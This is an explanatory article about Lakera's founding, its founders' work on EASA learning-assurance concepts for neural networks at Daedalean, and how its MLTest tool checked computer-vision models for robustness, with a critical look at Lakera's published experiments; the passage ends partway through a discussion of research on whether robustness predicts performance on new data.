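# Lakera's founding in Zurich and its early work testing computer-vision models

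## Who founded Lakera, and what did they bring from aviation?

Lakera is a Swiss software company that David Haber, Matthias Kraft and Mateo Rojas-Carulla founded in Zurich in 2021. Its first product, MLTest, tested computer-vision models for weaknesses before their developers put them to use. These models learn from example images to recognise what a camera sees, such as a runway in front of an aircraft. In 2023 Lakera turned to protecting applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The security company Check Point bought Lakera in October 2025.

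Haber and Kraft came from Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that was trying to build an autopilot that could replace the human pilot. Haber had led Daedalean's side of a study with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on how a regulator could trust a neural network on board an aircraft. Much of what the two men brought to Lakera is clearest in that study.

### The company in 2021

Top 100 Startups' *Top 100 2025* (2025), a Swiss ranking, lists February 2021 as the month of incorporation. Stackforce's *David Haber*, a copy of Haber's professional profile, lists him as starting at Lakera in March 2021. The company's registered name is Lakera AI AG. Moneyhouse's *Lakera AI AG* includes an extract from the Swiss commercial register, which lists the company's purpose as developing and selling software and advising on artificial intelligence. On 4 May 2021 the company added a conditional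 capital provision to its articles, allowing it to issue shares later to people who hold options or conversion rights. This is an ordinary step for a start-up and does not show that anyone had invested yet.

The first known funding round came two years later. Nordic 9's *Lakera to raise $10 million in seed funding* (2023) dates it to 7 June 2023 and lists Redalpine, Fly Ventures and Inovia Capital among the investors. Lakera announced the round only in October, several months after closing it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lakera and Deasie raise funding* (2023). The company's profile on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, *Lakera*, lists no earlier round, so it is unclear who funded the first two years.

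### The founders

Haber studied computer science at Imperial College London and then worked on deep learning for medical diagnostics at Soma Analytics, a London company. He joined Daedalean as its first employee in October 2016, the year it started. His profile lists his title as Head of AI, but a 2020 Daedalean press release lists it as Head of ML (machine learning).

Kraft has a doctorate in physics, also from Imperial. At Daedalean he was first a computer-vision research engineer and later Head of Visual Positioning. Visual positioning means calculating an aircraft's location from images taken by its cameras.

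Rojas-Carulla has no known connection with Daedalean. Welcome to the Jungle's list of Lakera's leaders includes an unnamed entry that can only be his, with a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning and jobs at Google and Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company. Carbonara, Arnon and colleagues, writing for Citi Ventures, which invested in Lakera in 2024, instead list Credit Suisse, Google and Facebook in *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts*. Sources also differ on his title at Lakera. A caption in Fortune's *Lakera snags $20 million* (2024) calls him chief product officer, while Citi Ventures and Lakera's website call him CSO without spelling out the letters. Kraft was chief technology officer.

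Lakera has sometimes described its founders' aviation experience generously. In Pulse 2.0's interview *Lakera*, Haber said that he and Kraft had "spent the last decade building autonomous flight systems". But Daedalean was founded only in 2016, and Haber worked there for four years and two months, according to his own profile.

### Datasets, generalisation and distribution shift

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that the computer follows. Nobody can write rules that locate a runway from the pixels of a camera image accurately enough for landing, so developers use supervised learning. People mark the runway in a collection of images, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, usually millions of them, until the network's output is close to the marks.

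A network can reach that point by memorising the images, in which case it will fail on new ones. To find out, developers split their data into three sets:

- The training set contains the images from which the algorithm learns.
- The validation set lets developers compare candidate networks and settings along the way.
- The test set stays out of use until they have chosen a network, and then gives a measure of how it performs on fresh data.

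The test set is necessary because the validation set becomes less reliable as a team repeatedly uses it to choose between models. A team that tries fifty models and keeps the highest scorer has partly picked the one that happened to suit the validation images.

Generalisation is how well a model performs on data outside its training set. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, set out the mathematics in a report that Daedalean prepared with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Let E_in be the model's average error on the training images, which developers can calculate. Let E_out be its expected error over all the images it could meet in use, which they can only estimate. A typical result in learning theory then has this form:

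P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

P is the probability over random draws of the training set. If δ is 0.01, the error in use will exceed the error in training by less than ε in more than 99 draws out of 100. For a given family of models, ε shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. More complex models will probably need more data to reach the same ε.

The result holds only if the training images come from the same probability distribution as the images the network receives in use. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. Suppose a team trains its network on Swiss runways in summer, and an aircraft then approaches a runway under snow. The network may still find the runway, but the formula no longer gives any reason to expect that, however large the training set was.

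Rojas-Carulla had worked on this problem outside aviation. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), he, Bernhard Schölkopf, Richard Turner and Jonas Peters proposed a method for making predictions in a new task whose data differ from those of the training tasks. The method searches for a subset of the input variables that has the same relation to the target in every training task, meaning that the target's conditional distribution given the subset does not change. It then predicts from that subset and ignores the other variables, even if they looked informative in training. When the tasks differ only through interventions on variables other than the target, the target's direct causes form such a subset.

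The four proved that predicting from an invariant subset is optimal in an adversarial setting, which roughly means that it does best on the worst task an opponent could choose. They acknowledged that an invariant subset may not exist, and their algorithm found one only when it had enough training tasks. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2018, and later work such as *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) cites it. This research gave the founder without an aviation background experience with distribution shift.

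### Why conventional certification does not fit a trained network

Aviation authorities approve conventional software largely by examining how engineers developed it. The usual procedure, development assurance, follows a V shape. On the way down, engineers divide the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system, then for each piece of software and hardware. They build the pieces at the bottom, and on the way up they verify each level against its requirements. This works because people wrote the code, and a reviewer can read it and see which requirement each part serves.

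The reviewer of a neural network has little to read. The training code may be flawless, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of parameters that nobody can inspect or understand one by one. Daedalean's press release on the EASA study, which survives in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), lists other obstacles. Engineers struggle to keep a complete description of what the network should do, and they cannot guarantee that it does nothing else. The regulations of the time offered no accepted way to show that a machine-learning system complied with them.

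Haber later said in a 2023 episode of the podcast The Secure Developer, *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber*, that a neural network that is 96% or 97% accurate may be a good one, while aviation requires a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts right answers per image and the second normally counts failures of a complete system per hour of flight. A landing system processes many images during one approach, so conventional software can filter out a single wrong answer. It has much more trouble with several wrong answers in a row, which might happen if the sun stays low behind the runway for the whole approach. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also analysed how long the network's errors persist.

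### The EASA study and the W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean worked on these problems together from July 2019 to March 2020, in a project called "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks". Haber led it for Daedalean and Guillaume Soudain for EASA. They produced a 135-page report and published 104 pages of it. Its main proposal was learning assurance, EASA's name for the steps meant to show that a trained model can be trusted in a safety-critical system. The report arranged those steps in a W-shaped process adapted from the V-shaped one.

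The running example was Daedalean's visual landing guidance, which Balduzzi and colleagues describe as it stood in 2021. A single forward-looking camera films the ground, and a neural network finds the runways in view. Once the system has locked on to a runway, a second network extracts its geometry from a cropped part of the image. Conventional software uses that geometry to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its deviation from the correct glide path. A separate detector guards against distribution shift during flight by checking whether incoming images still resemble those for which the performance guarantees hold.

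Applied to this system, the W-shaped process runs as follows:

1. Requirements management: Engineers write down what the system must do and under what conditions, and assign part of this to the machine-learning component. Daedalean limited its system to hard-surface runways, by day, in weather clear enough to fly by sight.
2. Data management: The team defines the operating space, meaning all the inputs the system could receive within those limits, and collects and labels images to cover it. Weather, time of day, location, the aircraft's position and angle, brightness and contrast all help to define the space. Such a list can miss features that are hard to name, so the team may also let an algorithm look for patterns in a large pool of unlabelled images. Labelling errors should be small and average out to zero. The training, validation and test sets must be independent samples from the same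 distribution.
3. Learning process management: Before training starts, the team decides how to measure error, which network designs to try, how to choose between them, and what software and hardware to train on.
4. Model training: The team trains candidates on the training set, compares them on the validation set, adjusts and repeats until it has a best one.
5. Learning process verification: The team runs the chosen network on the test set, estimates how it will perform on unseen data and studies the cases where it fails. It also examines robustness, which is how little the output changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Daedalean, for example, blurred small squares of the runway image to measure the network's sensitivity.
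6. Model implementation: Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machines they trained it on.
7. Inference model verification and integration: They check the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy, since the conversion can affect all three, and connect it to the conventional software that filters and tracks its output.
8. Independent data and learning verification: The team goes back to the data, checks that everyone used the sets correctly throughout, and confirms that the images did cover the operating space.
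9. Requirements verification: Engineers test the complete system against the requirements from the first step.

The sequence forms a W because it goes down to training, up to verification of the trained network, down again to the aircraft's hardware and up to the final check. Engineers may go back a step, for instance to collect more images when verification reveals a gap in the data. They have to control these returns carefully, because if failures on the test set guide the next round of training, the test set becomes a second validation set and no longer gives an independent measure.

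The first report was itself unclear on this point. In the sequel, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call its wording "somewhat misleading" and specify that the cycle of training and validation must not involve the test set. (The sequel dates from 2021; the 2024 version adds an appendix.)

### How far the study got

Daedalean claimed in a press release that the analyses showed "the feasibility of guaranteeing safety for neural networks" at the appropriate levels of criticality. In the same release, Haber said more cautiously that neural networks needed more work before full certification. EASA called the report a first major step, but noted that it was based on assumptions and one use case. In slides from November of that year, EASA (2020) concluded that a guarantee of generalisation is crucial to learning assurance, and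 that traditional safety assessment methods can accommodate neural networks with some adaptation.

The caution was justified because the process produces a guarantee only if the data represent the operating space, and nobody can list everything that belongs in that space for camera images. Steps 2 and 8 reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it.

A year later, in March 2021, Daedalean flew eighteen approaches in Florida with FAA researchers present. Balduzzi and colleagues reported that the system "performed well" and that they understood its failures well. This is Daedalean's assessment of its own product, based on two flights, and the FAA states that the report is not FAA policy. The report does show that a development team could follow the W-shaped process from start to finish on a real system.

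Neither Haber nor Kraft is among that report's sixteen authors. The sequel to the EASA study examined the detection of other aircraft, and neither is among its seven Daedalean authors. The two sides signed the contract for the sequel on 1 July 2020, according to the aviation magazine Vertical, and the work lasted until May 2021. According to his profile, Haber left Daedalean in December 2020, about halfway through the work. It is unclear when Kraft left.

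Haber still described safety in aviation terms after he had moved on. In the 2023 podcast he defined it as a system behaving correctly "within its operating conditions", and compared the altitude limits of an aircraft with the patient groups on which a medical device has been tested. He argued that a developer can put strong safeguards in place within a small, well-defined space and make no promise about anything outside it. Steps 1 and 2 follow the same reasoning. MLTest, a tool for testing datasets and trained models, partly overlapped with steps 2 and 5. Of the three founders, only Haber remained on Lakera's board in May 2026, according to the register data in OnlineInfo.ch's *Lakera AI AG* (2026).

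EASA has since updated the W-shaped process. The project that produced EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* used the process as a reference. The report recommends methods and tools for approving machine-learning systems. EASA is still developing its guidelines for certifying AI in aviation, and learning assurance is central to them. According to Haber's profile, the aerospace company Destinus bought Daedalean in November 2025.

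## How did MLTest test a computer-vision model?

Developers ran MLTest on their own model and images. The program made changes to the images that might occur in use, such as blurring or darkening, and checked whether the model still gave suitable answers. It also looked for groups of images on which the model performed badly, and for gaps in the dataset. Most of the available information comes from Lakera's blog and from a mirrored copy of the README (introductory file) in its code repository. The README is undated and many of the blog's dates are for later updates, so it is mostly unclear when Lakera added each feature.

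### The missing answer key

Developers can score a model on a test set because people have labelled the images. New images have no labels, so developers need another way to tell whether the model's output is right. Software testers call this the test oracle problem. Lakera gives the example of a model that diagnoses cancer from pictures of tissue. Pathologists could label more pictures, but the pictures are scarce, labelling them is expensive, and nobody could label enough to cover every combination of colour, microscope and zoom level.

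Lakera used metamorphic relations, which are rules for how the correct output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Lakera illustrates this with a function that squares numbers, for which f(−x) = f(x). If a program returns 49 for 7 and 48 for −7, a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the square of 7.

A model should give the same answer after many changes to an image. A rotated dog is still a dog, and a tissue sample that contains cancer still contains it after a half turn. Other changes should alter the answer in a predictable way. Lakera mentions a gauge, where flipping the picture horizontally should mirror the model's reading. On a symmetrical dial that runs from 0 to 100, for example, a reading of 30 should become 70.

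If the original image has a label, a tester can use the same label for the altered copy and check the model's output against it. If the original has no label, the tester can still compare the model's outputs for the two images. Volhejn (2023) recommends this comparison in *Your validation set won't tell you if a model generalizes*, on Lakera's blog, arguing that a model whose prediction changes after a tiny alteration is brittle "no matter the true label".

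### Searching for failures

A metamorphic relation can expose a wrong answer, but the tester still has to find images that produce one. Fuzz testing looks for failures in ordinary software by automatically feeding a program random or unexpected inputs, often until it crashes. Lakera explains that purely random changes to pixels work badly for vision models because there are so many possible images that most of the search is wasted. A vision model also rarely crashes when it fails, and may instead call a dog a cat. After enough random changes, the image may no longer show anything recognisable, so there is no right answer to check the model's output against.

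Fuzz testers usually start from a real image and alter it according to rules. The research tool DeepHunter picks random transformations that leave the label unchanged. Another, DLFuzz, alters images to activate neurons that were rarely active during training, because failures may be more likely when those neurons are active. Lakera gives the example of adding fog of random intensity, or glare of random intensity and position, to pictures of roundabouts. Such changes can fill gaps in a dataset. For example, a team building a robot to inspect wind turbines may have pictures of turbines in sunshine and of other things in rain, but few of turbines in rain.

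Lakera says MLTest borrowed techniques from fuzz testing, but it is unclear which search method the program used. It probably did not depend on DLFuzz's. In a guide for Roboflow, a platform for training vision models, Rojas-Carulla (2023) connected MLTest to a model with two short pieces of code. One read the images and labels, and the other sent an image to the model and collected its prediction. This arrangement gave MLTest no access to the model's neurons. Deschenaux, who compared several object detectors for Lakera's blog, adds that the tests used mild changes that often occur in practice, rather than adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that will fool a particular model.

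### The model tests

Lakera's README lists five kinds of model test:

- Stress tests: MLTest varies the images in realistic ways and shows where the model is stable and where it is not.
- Robustness unit tests: MLTest generates altered copies of the images and tests the model on them. (A unit test in ordinary software is a small check of one piece of behaviour.)
- Performance unit tests: MLTest looks for slices of the dataset on which the model does worse than expected.
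- Metadata unit tests: The developer picks a slice using metadata, which is information stored with each image, such as the camera model or the customer's site. The test checks that performance on that slice stays above a set minimum.
- Failure clustering: MLTest collects the images on which the model fails and groups similar ones together.

The stress tests and robustness unit tests overlap, since both use altered images. Lakera's examples suggest that a stress test gradually increases a change to find where the model fails. A demonstration page uploaded by the account max-lakera to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists fourteen changes. They include five kinds of blur and noise, glare, image compression, a shift in perspective, and horizontal and vertical flips.

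The other tests check for weaknesses that an average score hides. In a post for Lakera, Kraft recalled choosing between two models for a customer demonstration and picking the one with the better overall score. At an internal demonstration a few days later, he found that this model had become worse at that site, while the rejected one had not. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) warn in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* that such differences between subsets can exceed 20%. All three Lakera founders co-wrote the paper.

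Metadata tests can find this kind of problem only if someone has recorded the relevant feature, whereas failure clustering needs less foresight. According to *Continuous testing and model selection with Lakera and Voxel51* (Arias, 2023), MLTest grouped failures using the customer's metadata, metadata it added itself, and image embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from an image, and similar images usually have similar lists. If many failures have similar embeddings, a developer can look at the images and work out what they have in common, such as a shadow or an unusual camera angle.

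Lakera also added fairness tests, which compare a model's results for different groups of people. One measure that Lakera (2022) lists is equalized odds, which a model satisfies if its rates of correct detections and false alarms are each the same for every group. Lakera acknowledged that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, and that the realistic aim was to make biases visible.

### The data tests

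A model may also fail because of its data, so MLTest tested datasets too. Its representativity tests looked for kinds of images that were too rare, by clustering the images or counting them by metadata. Lakera gives the example of a driving system that can't be expected to handle roundabouts well because its training data contain few or none, even if every image is intact and correctly labelled. In medical imaging, a developer could require a minimum number of images for each gender.

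The shortcut tests looked for accidental cues. Suppose most of the tumour images in a dataset come from one hospital, whose scanner gives them a slightly pink tint. A model can then score well by recognising the tint, but it will fail at a hospital with a different scanner. The README says only that MLTest extracted signals that might lead to such shortcuts. One method, described by Homeyer and colleagues, is to remove the tumour regions from the images and train a simple model on what remains. If this model still predicts the diagnosis better than chance, the dataset contains an accidental cue. It is unclear whether MLTest did anything similar.

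### The medical suites

Metamorphic relations depend on the subject, and Lakera built two sets of robustness tests for medicine. The pathology suite imitated dust, oily fingerprints, threads that spoil the focus, and stray cells that contaminate a biopsy during processing (Lakera, 2022). The radiology suite imitated double exposures, dead pixels, marks from static electricity, and the lines left by the grids that reduce scattered X-rays (Lakera, 2023). Both suites also varied focus, lighting and image quality.

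These tests depend on a medical judgement that the fault does not change the diagnosis. That is reasonable for a speck of dust beside a tumour, but less so for a large speck that covers the tumour.

### Running MLTest before a release

MLTest ran on the customer's own infrastructure, and Lakera promises in its README that data and models never leave it. This matters to a hospital that cannot send out patient images. Images still leave, however, if the model runs elsewhere. In Rojas-Carulla's guide, for example, MLTest ran locally but sent images to a model on Roboflow's servers.

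A developer could start the tests with a few lines of Python, or package MLTest in a Docker container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The developer could then add the container to the automated pipeline that checks each new version of a company's software. Lakera called this a quality gate. Lakera said that ordinary software teams "test-to-ship", releasing a version only after it passes its tests, while vision teams too often "ship-to-test" and discover faults once the model is in use.

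Testing every altered image takes computing time. Applying each of the fourteen changes from the demonstration page once to 200 images requires 2,800 predictions, plus 200 for the originals. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, by Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, describes the need for thousands of model runs as a problem for this general type of testing, especially when the model's provider charges for each one.

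### The risk score

MLTest summarised its results in a risk score from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Deschenaux defines the score as the percentage of the dataset on which the robustness tests heavily affect the model's behaviour. For example, if a team blurred 200 images and the model's output changed heavily on 46 of them, the risk score for blur would be 100 × 46 / 200 = 23.

Lakera's blog does not give a formula, but the definition suggests the following reconstruction for a single change T:

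R(T) = (100 / N) × Σ 1[ d( f(T(xᵢ)), T′(f(xᵢ)) ) > τ ]

N is the number of images, xᵢ is one of them, f(xᵢ) is the model's output for it, and T(xᵢ) is the altered image. T′ adjusts the original output as the metamorphic relation requires, leaving it unchanged for the dog and mirroring the reading for the gauge. The function d measures the distance between the two outputs, and τ is the distance above which a difference counts as heavy. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the affected images.

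For a model that sorts images into classes, d can measure whether the class changed. For a model that draws boxes around objects, someone must decide how many boxes may move or vanish before the change counts as heavy. Lakera's blog does not specify d or τ, so readers cannot recalculate its scores from the blog alone.

It is also unclear how MLTest combined its tests. Deschenaux reports a score for each risk factor, such as blur or lighting, that combines several tests. Suppose noise affects 6 of the same 200 images, for a score of 3. Averaging this with the blur score of 23 gives a combined score of 13. Counting every image that fails at least one test instead gives a score between 23 and 26, depending on how many images fail both. Volhejn adds that the overall score also included tests of things other than robustness, in which case it may not be a percentage of images.

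A score from a small dataset is also imprecise. If the 200 images are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 23 runs from about 17 to 29. Homeyer and colleagues recommend reporting such intervals with any measure of performance.

For stress tests, Lakera plotted a similar percentage against the strength of the change. Its published example is pixel dropout, which imitates the loss of data packets between a camera and a computer. As more pixels disappear, the model fails on more of the dataset. Lakera marks the model as entering a higher-risk zone once more than 20% of its predictions are unstable. It gives no reason for the 20% threshold, which would be far too lenient for some uses. The curve lets a developer estimate how much data loss the model can tolerate, which a single score cannot do.

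### What the tests could miss

A model that is consistently wrong looks robust if the test only compares its outputs with each other. A tumour detector that answers "no tumour" to every image would have a risk score of 0, because blur would never change its answer. If a tenth of the images contained tumours, it would also be 90% accurate, despite missing every tumour. The documentation of raitap, another robustness tool, likewise acknowledges that without labels, a successful attack shows that the model's decision is brittle, but not that it is wrong.

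MLTest's performance tests, metadata tests and failure clustering could expose such a detector because they measure errors, which requires labelled images. Lakera also advised teams to keep a regression set of difficult images on which earlier versions had failed, and to test every new version on it.

Some changes alter the right answer. A 6 becomes a 9 after a half turn, and a road sign pointing left points right after a horizontal flip. A test that requires the same answer will count a model's correct new answer as a failure. None of MLTest's other checks clearly solves this problem, so the developer has to switch off unsuitable tests or specify how the answer should change. The strength of a change matters too. Homeyer and colleagues show an image of a prostate sample going from clearly usable to clearly unusable as blur increases, and they found no sharp boundary between the two.

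The robustness tests also cover only changes that somebody has thought of and can imitate. Homeyer and colleagues write that synthetic images "cannot replace original real-world data for test datasets", because the techniques for making them simplify real-world variation. This does not rule out using altered images to look for weaknesses during development, as MLTest did, but it casts some doubt on Lakera's claim, in its radiology announcement, that robustness tests are "a great predictor of model performance in the wild". Failure clustering can reveal a problem that nobody predicted, but only if the dataset already contains examples of it. Representativity tests can show that night images are rare, but may overlook a condition that is absent from the dataset and not recorded in any metadata field.

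Repeated testing makes this worse. Rojas-Carulla suggested that a team whose model handles noise badly could train it on more noisy images and run MLTest again. This may well help the model handle noise, but the risk score becomes less reliable with repeated use, just as a validation set does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that improving one measure of reliability may not improve others.

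### Comparison with aviation

EASA's 2021 draft guidance on learning assurance, which Aviation Today (2021) quotes, described the main challenge as guaranteeing adequate performance on "unseen operational data". MLTest worked on the same problem but covered fewer of the steps:

| Check in aviation | Closest part of MLTest |
|---|---|
| Define the conditions in which the system will operate | No known test, though Lakera advised developers to do this first |
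| Show that the data cover those conditions | Representativity tests |
| Measure performance on independent test data | Performance tests, with the developer responsible for keeping the data independent |
| Examine robustness and study failures | Stress tests, robustness unit tests and failure clustering |
| Check the network again after converting it for the aircraft's computer | Model comparison, which Arias recommends after compressing a model, but no known test of the aircraft's hardware |

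MLTest also produced evidence of weaknesses, but an aviation regulator wants an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A low risk score could support part of that argument if the developer could justify the choice of changes and thresholds.

Given the overlap, Haber and Kraft's work at Daedalean probably influenced MLTest, but no known statement by a founder traces the product to the EASA study. Lakera's posts on testing mostly cite other sources. Lakera took its definition of an operational domain from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. *Why we need better data management for mission-critical AI* (Rojas-Carulla, 2023) relied on the draft EU AI Act and general guidance about data safety. Metamorphic relations and fuzz testing came from ordinary software testing.

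## What did Lakera's published tests show?

Lakera published three experiments with MLTest on its blog, comparing each model's risk score with its standard accuracy score. They show that mild changes to an image can disrupt a model that does well on ordinary images. Only one experiment checked whether the model with the better risk score also did better on real images from a new source, and it compared just two networks. Lakera also published a case study about its customer Privately, a company that estimates people's ages from their faces.

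### Mean average precision

Two of the experiments tested object detectors. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "helmet", and a confidence. The usual accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which developers calculate in four steps:

1. Match the boxes: They compare the detector's boxes with the ones people drew when labelling the images. A box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with a labelled object that no other box has already matched. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5.
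2. Rank the boxes: They sort the boxes for one class from most to least confident and go down the list. At each box, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far.
3. Average over recall: They average the precision over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, which gives the average precision for that class.
4. Average over classes: The mean of these figures is the mAP.

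Suppose the images contain four helmets and the detector draws five helmet boxes, of which the first, second and fourth on the list are correct. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed helmet counts as 0. In the simplest version of the calculation, average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If the detector's average precision for safety vests is 0.31, its mAP over the two classes is 0.50. A detector that scores 0.50 on both classes has the same mAP but is much worse at finding helmets.

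### Fourteen detectors on COCO

Deschenaux tested fourteen ready-made detectors on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Ten were YOLO models from Ultralytics, five sizes each of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. The other four were versions of Meta's DETR, which uses a transformer, the network design behind most language models. MLTest made barely visible changes to the photographs.

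The changes had a large effect on both YOLO and DETR models. The YOLO models were sensitive even to some changes that their developers had used as augmentations, including median blur and conversion to grey. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Deschenaux writes in one place that larger YOLO models are generally more robust, and in another that robustness shows no significant and consistent increase with size. The larger YOLO models did worse on low-quality images, and the larger DETR models were no more robust than the smaller ones.

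Deschenaux also claims that transformer-based models "achieve better metrics than YOLO on the validation set" but are much less robust. The post's own mAP figures, here out of 100, only partly support the claim about metrics:

| Family | mAP, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 27.7, 36.2, 43.6, 47.3, 48.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 31.7, 39.0, 44.9, 47.4, 48.5 |
| DETR | 41.7, 43.5, 43.4, 43.8 |

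Every DETR model has a higher mAP than the two smallest models in each YOLO family, but a lower mAP than the two largest. DETR's average across all sizes is higher, at 43.1 to YOLO's 41.5, which may be what Deschenaux meant. Lakera later added YOLOv8 to the post and reported that its better performance had not made it more robust. In these figures, however, YOLOv8 is clearly better than YOLOv5 only at the three smaller sizes.

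The transformer design may not explain DETR's poor robustness. Deschenaux inspected the code, found that DETR's developers had used very few augmentations in training, and asked whether this was the cause. The experiment cannot settle the question because the model families differed in both design and training. It showed that the detectors were sensitive to small changes, but it included no photographs from a new source, so it did not show that the more sensitive detectors would do worse in use.

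### Three detectors for construction sites

For the Roboflow guide, Rojas-Carulla trained three detectors on photographs of construction sites:

- Model A had no augmentations.
- Model B had several augmentations, all at Roboflow's default settings.
- Model C started from the trained model A and continued training with horizontal and vertical flips.

All three had an mAP of around 0.5. Lakera's published copy of the guide gives the underlying network as YOLOv8, while Roboflow's gives it as RF-DETR. It was almost certainly YOLOv8, because the guide dates from May 2023 and Roboflow released RF-DETR only in 2025.

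Models A and B also had the same overall risk score, 44. Model B handled blur and geometric changes better than model A, but it handled several kinds of noise worse, even though its training had included noise. A team should prefer model B if it expects blurred images and model A if it expects noisy ones. Rojas-Carulla presents this as a weakness of mAP, but the difference does not show in the overall risk score either, only in the separate scores for each type of change.

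Model C had a risk score of 49 and did worse than model B on every type of change, including flips. Rojas-Carulla concludes that "the non-augmented model is safer to deploy to production". But the comparison is with model B, which had augmentations, and only model A had none. The overall conclusion still holds for model A, because it had the same overall score as model B. The result for flips is harder to interpret, because model B may have done better on them as a result of its own augmentations. A developer would have to compare model C with model A, its starting point, to learn whether training with flips made the model worse at handling them.

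Rojas-Carulla trained each model only once, so some of the five-point gap may be due to chance. The results are a good reason to check an augmentation's effects, but not to avoid augmentations. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues trained more than 31,000 image classifiers for *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) and found that augmentations generally improved accuracy, particularly on data from a new source.

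### Two networks for tumour detection

The third experiment came closest to testing whether MLTest could predict performance in use. Volhejn used Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset of small image patches from the lymph nodes of breast cancer patients. The model predicts whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The patches come from five hospitals, and *Wilds* (2020), which introduced this version of the dataset, suggests that patches from different hospitals differ mainly in how the slides are stained. The training set comes from three hospitals, the validation set from a fourth and the test set from a fifth, so the final test involves a real distribution shift.

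Volhejn compared ResNet-34 with ResNet-101, a larger version of the same network design. He kept both networks' parameters fixed and trained only a final layer that turns their output into a diagnosis. He repeated this with different seeds, which are numbers that set the random choices in training.

The two networks were equally accurate on the validation hospital. A developer would then normally choose ResNet-34, which is smaller and faster. On the test hospital, however, ResNet-101 was 4 percentage points more accurate and made 25% fewer errors. Volhejn does not state the error rates, but these two figures imply them. If e is ResNet-34's error rate, ResNet-101's is 0.75e, and:

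e − 0.75e = 0.04, so e = 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16

ResNet-34 was therefore wrong on about 16% of the test patches and ResNet-101 on about 12%.

MLTest's robustness tests, which used only images from the validation hospital, gave every ResNet-101 model a lower risk score than every ResNet-34 model. The tests covered lighting, blur, image quality, viewpoint and noise. A developer who used the score to break the tie would have chosen ResNet-101, the better network.

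This is weaker evidence than the many seeds make it seem. All the ResNet-101 models shared the same frozen network and differed only in the final layer, and the same was true of the ResNet-34 models. The repetition shows that the difference in risk scores was not an accident of training the final layer, but it does not show that a lower risk score generally goes with better results at a new hospital. The experiment tests that with only one comparison, between two networks, and a random guess would have picked the right one half the time.

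Network size is another possible explanation. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that larger models and larger training sets significantly improve robustness to distribution shift. A developer who chose the larger network on size alone would also have been right. To separate the two explanations, Lakera would have needed to test many networks, including some large ones with poor risk scores.

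### Does robustness predict performance on new data?

Other researchers have run experiments on that scale, though not with MLTest. Some of the strongest doubts come from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), a study of 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. It reports that models robust to artificial changes were often little or no more robust to the differences between real datasets, and that techniques that protected models against artificial changes brought no consistent improvement on real data.

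*Wilds* cites that study and warns that robustness to one kind of shift need not carry over to another. Volhejn's experiment thus used a dataset whose creators doubted the kind of inference he drew from it. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) partly explains why robustness may not carry over. It reports that some methods helped with changes in texture and fine image detail, but not with others, such as a change of geographic region. Blur and noise tests may therefore help predict how a model will perform with a new camera, but be much less useful for predicting how it will perform in a new country.

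There is also evidence in Lakera's favour. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, studied 150 ImageNet models. They rotated each image or removed its colour, and scored how well the model's two predictions agreed:

EI = √(p × pₜ) if the predicted class stays the same, and 0 if it changes

Here p is the model's confidence on the original image and pₜ its confidence on the altered one. If a model predicts "dog" with confidence 0.9 and then 0.7, EI is √0.63, or about 0.79. Models with a higher average EI were also more accurate, with correlations above 0.8 on both familiar and new kinds of images. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.)

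When Deng and colleagues replaced EI with a common measure of distance between the two outputs, the correlation became weak on most of the datasets they compared. Lakera has not published the distance measure behind its risk score, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for MLTest.

In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (2022), Ng, Cho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more than 3,000 models. They made ten altered copies of each test example and calculated the share of copies that the model put in the class it chose most often. Models with more stable answers did better on new kinds of data. However, more than 90% of the models classified text, and the rest classified small images, such as pictures of house numbers.

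Both teams measured stability on the new data, which they could do because the method needs no labels. Volhejn measured it on the validation hospital's images and drew a conclusion about a different hospital, which is a larger inference. A developer with unlabelled images from the new hospital could have run MLTest's robustness tests on those instead.

The study by Wenzel and colleagues is closer to Lakera's set-up, and its results are less encouraging. One of its authors, Bernhard Schölkopf, had worked with Rojas-Carulla on invariant models. The team used 172 pairs of datasets, some drawn from Camelyon17, with the first dataset in each pair for training and the second for the final test. They applied 17 artificial corruptions to images from the first dataset and measured how well accuracy on the corrupted images predicted accuracy on the second.

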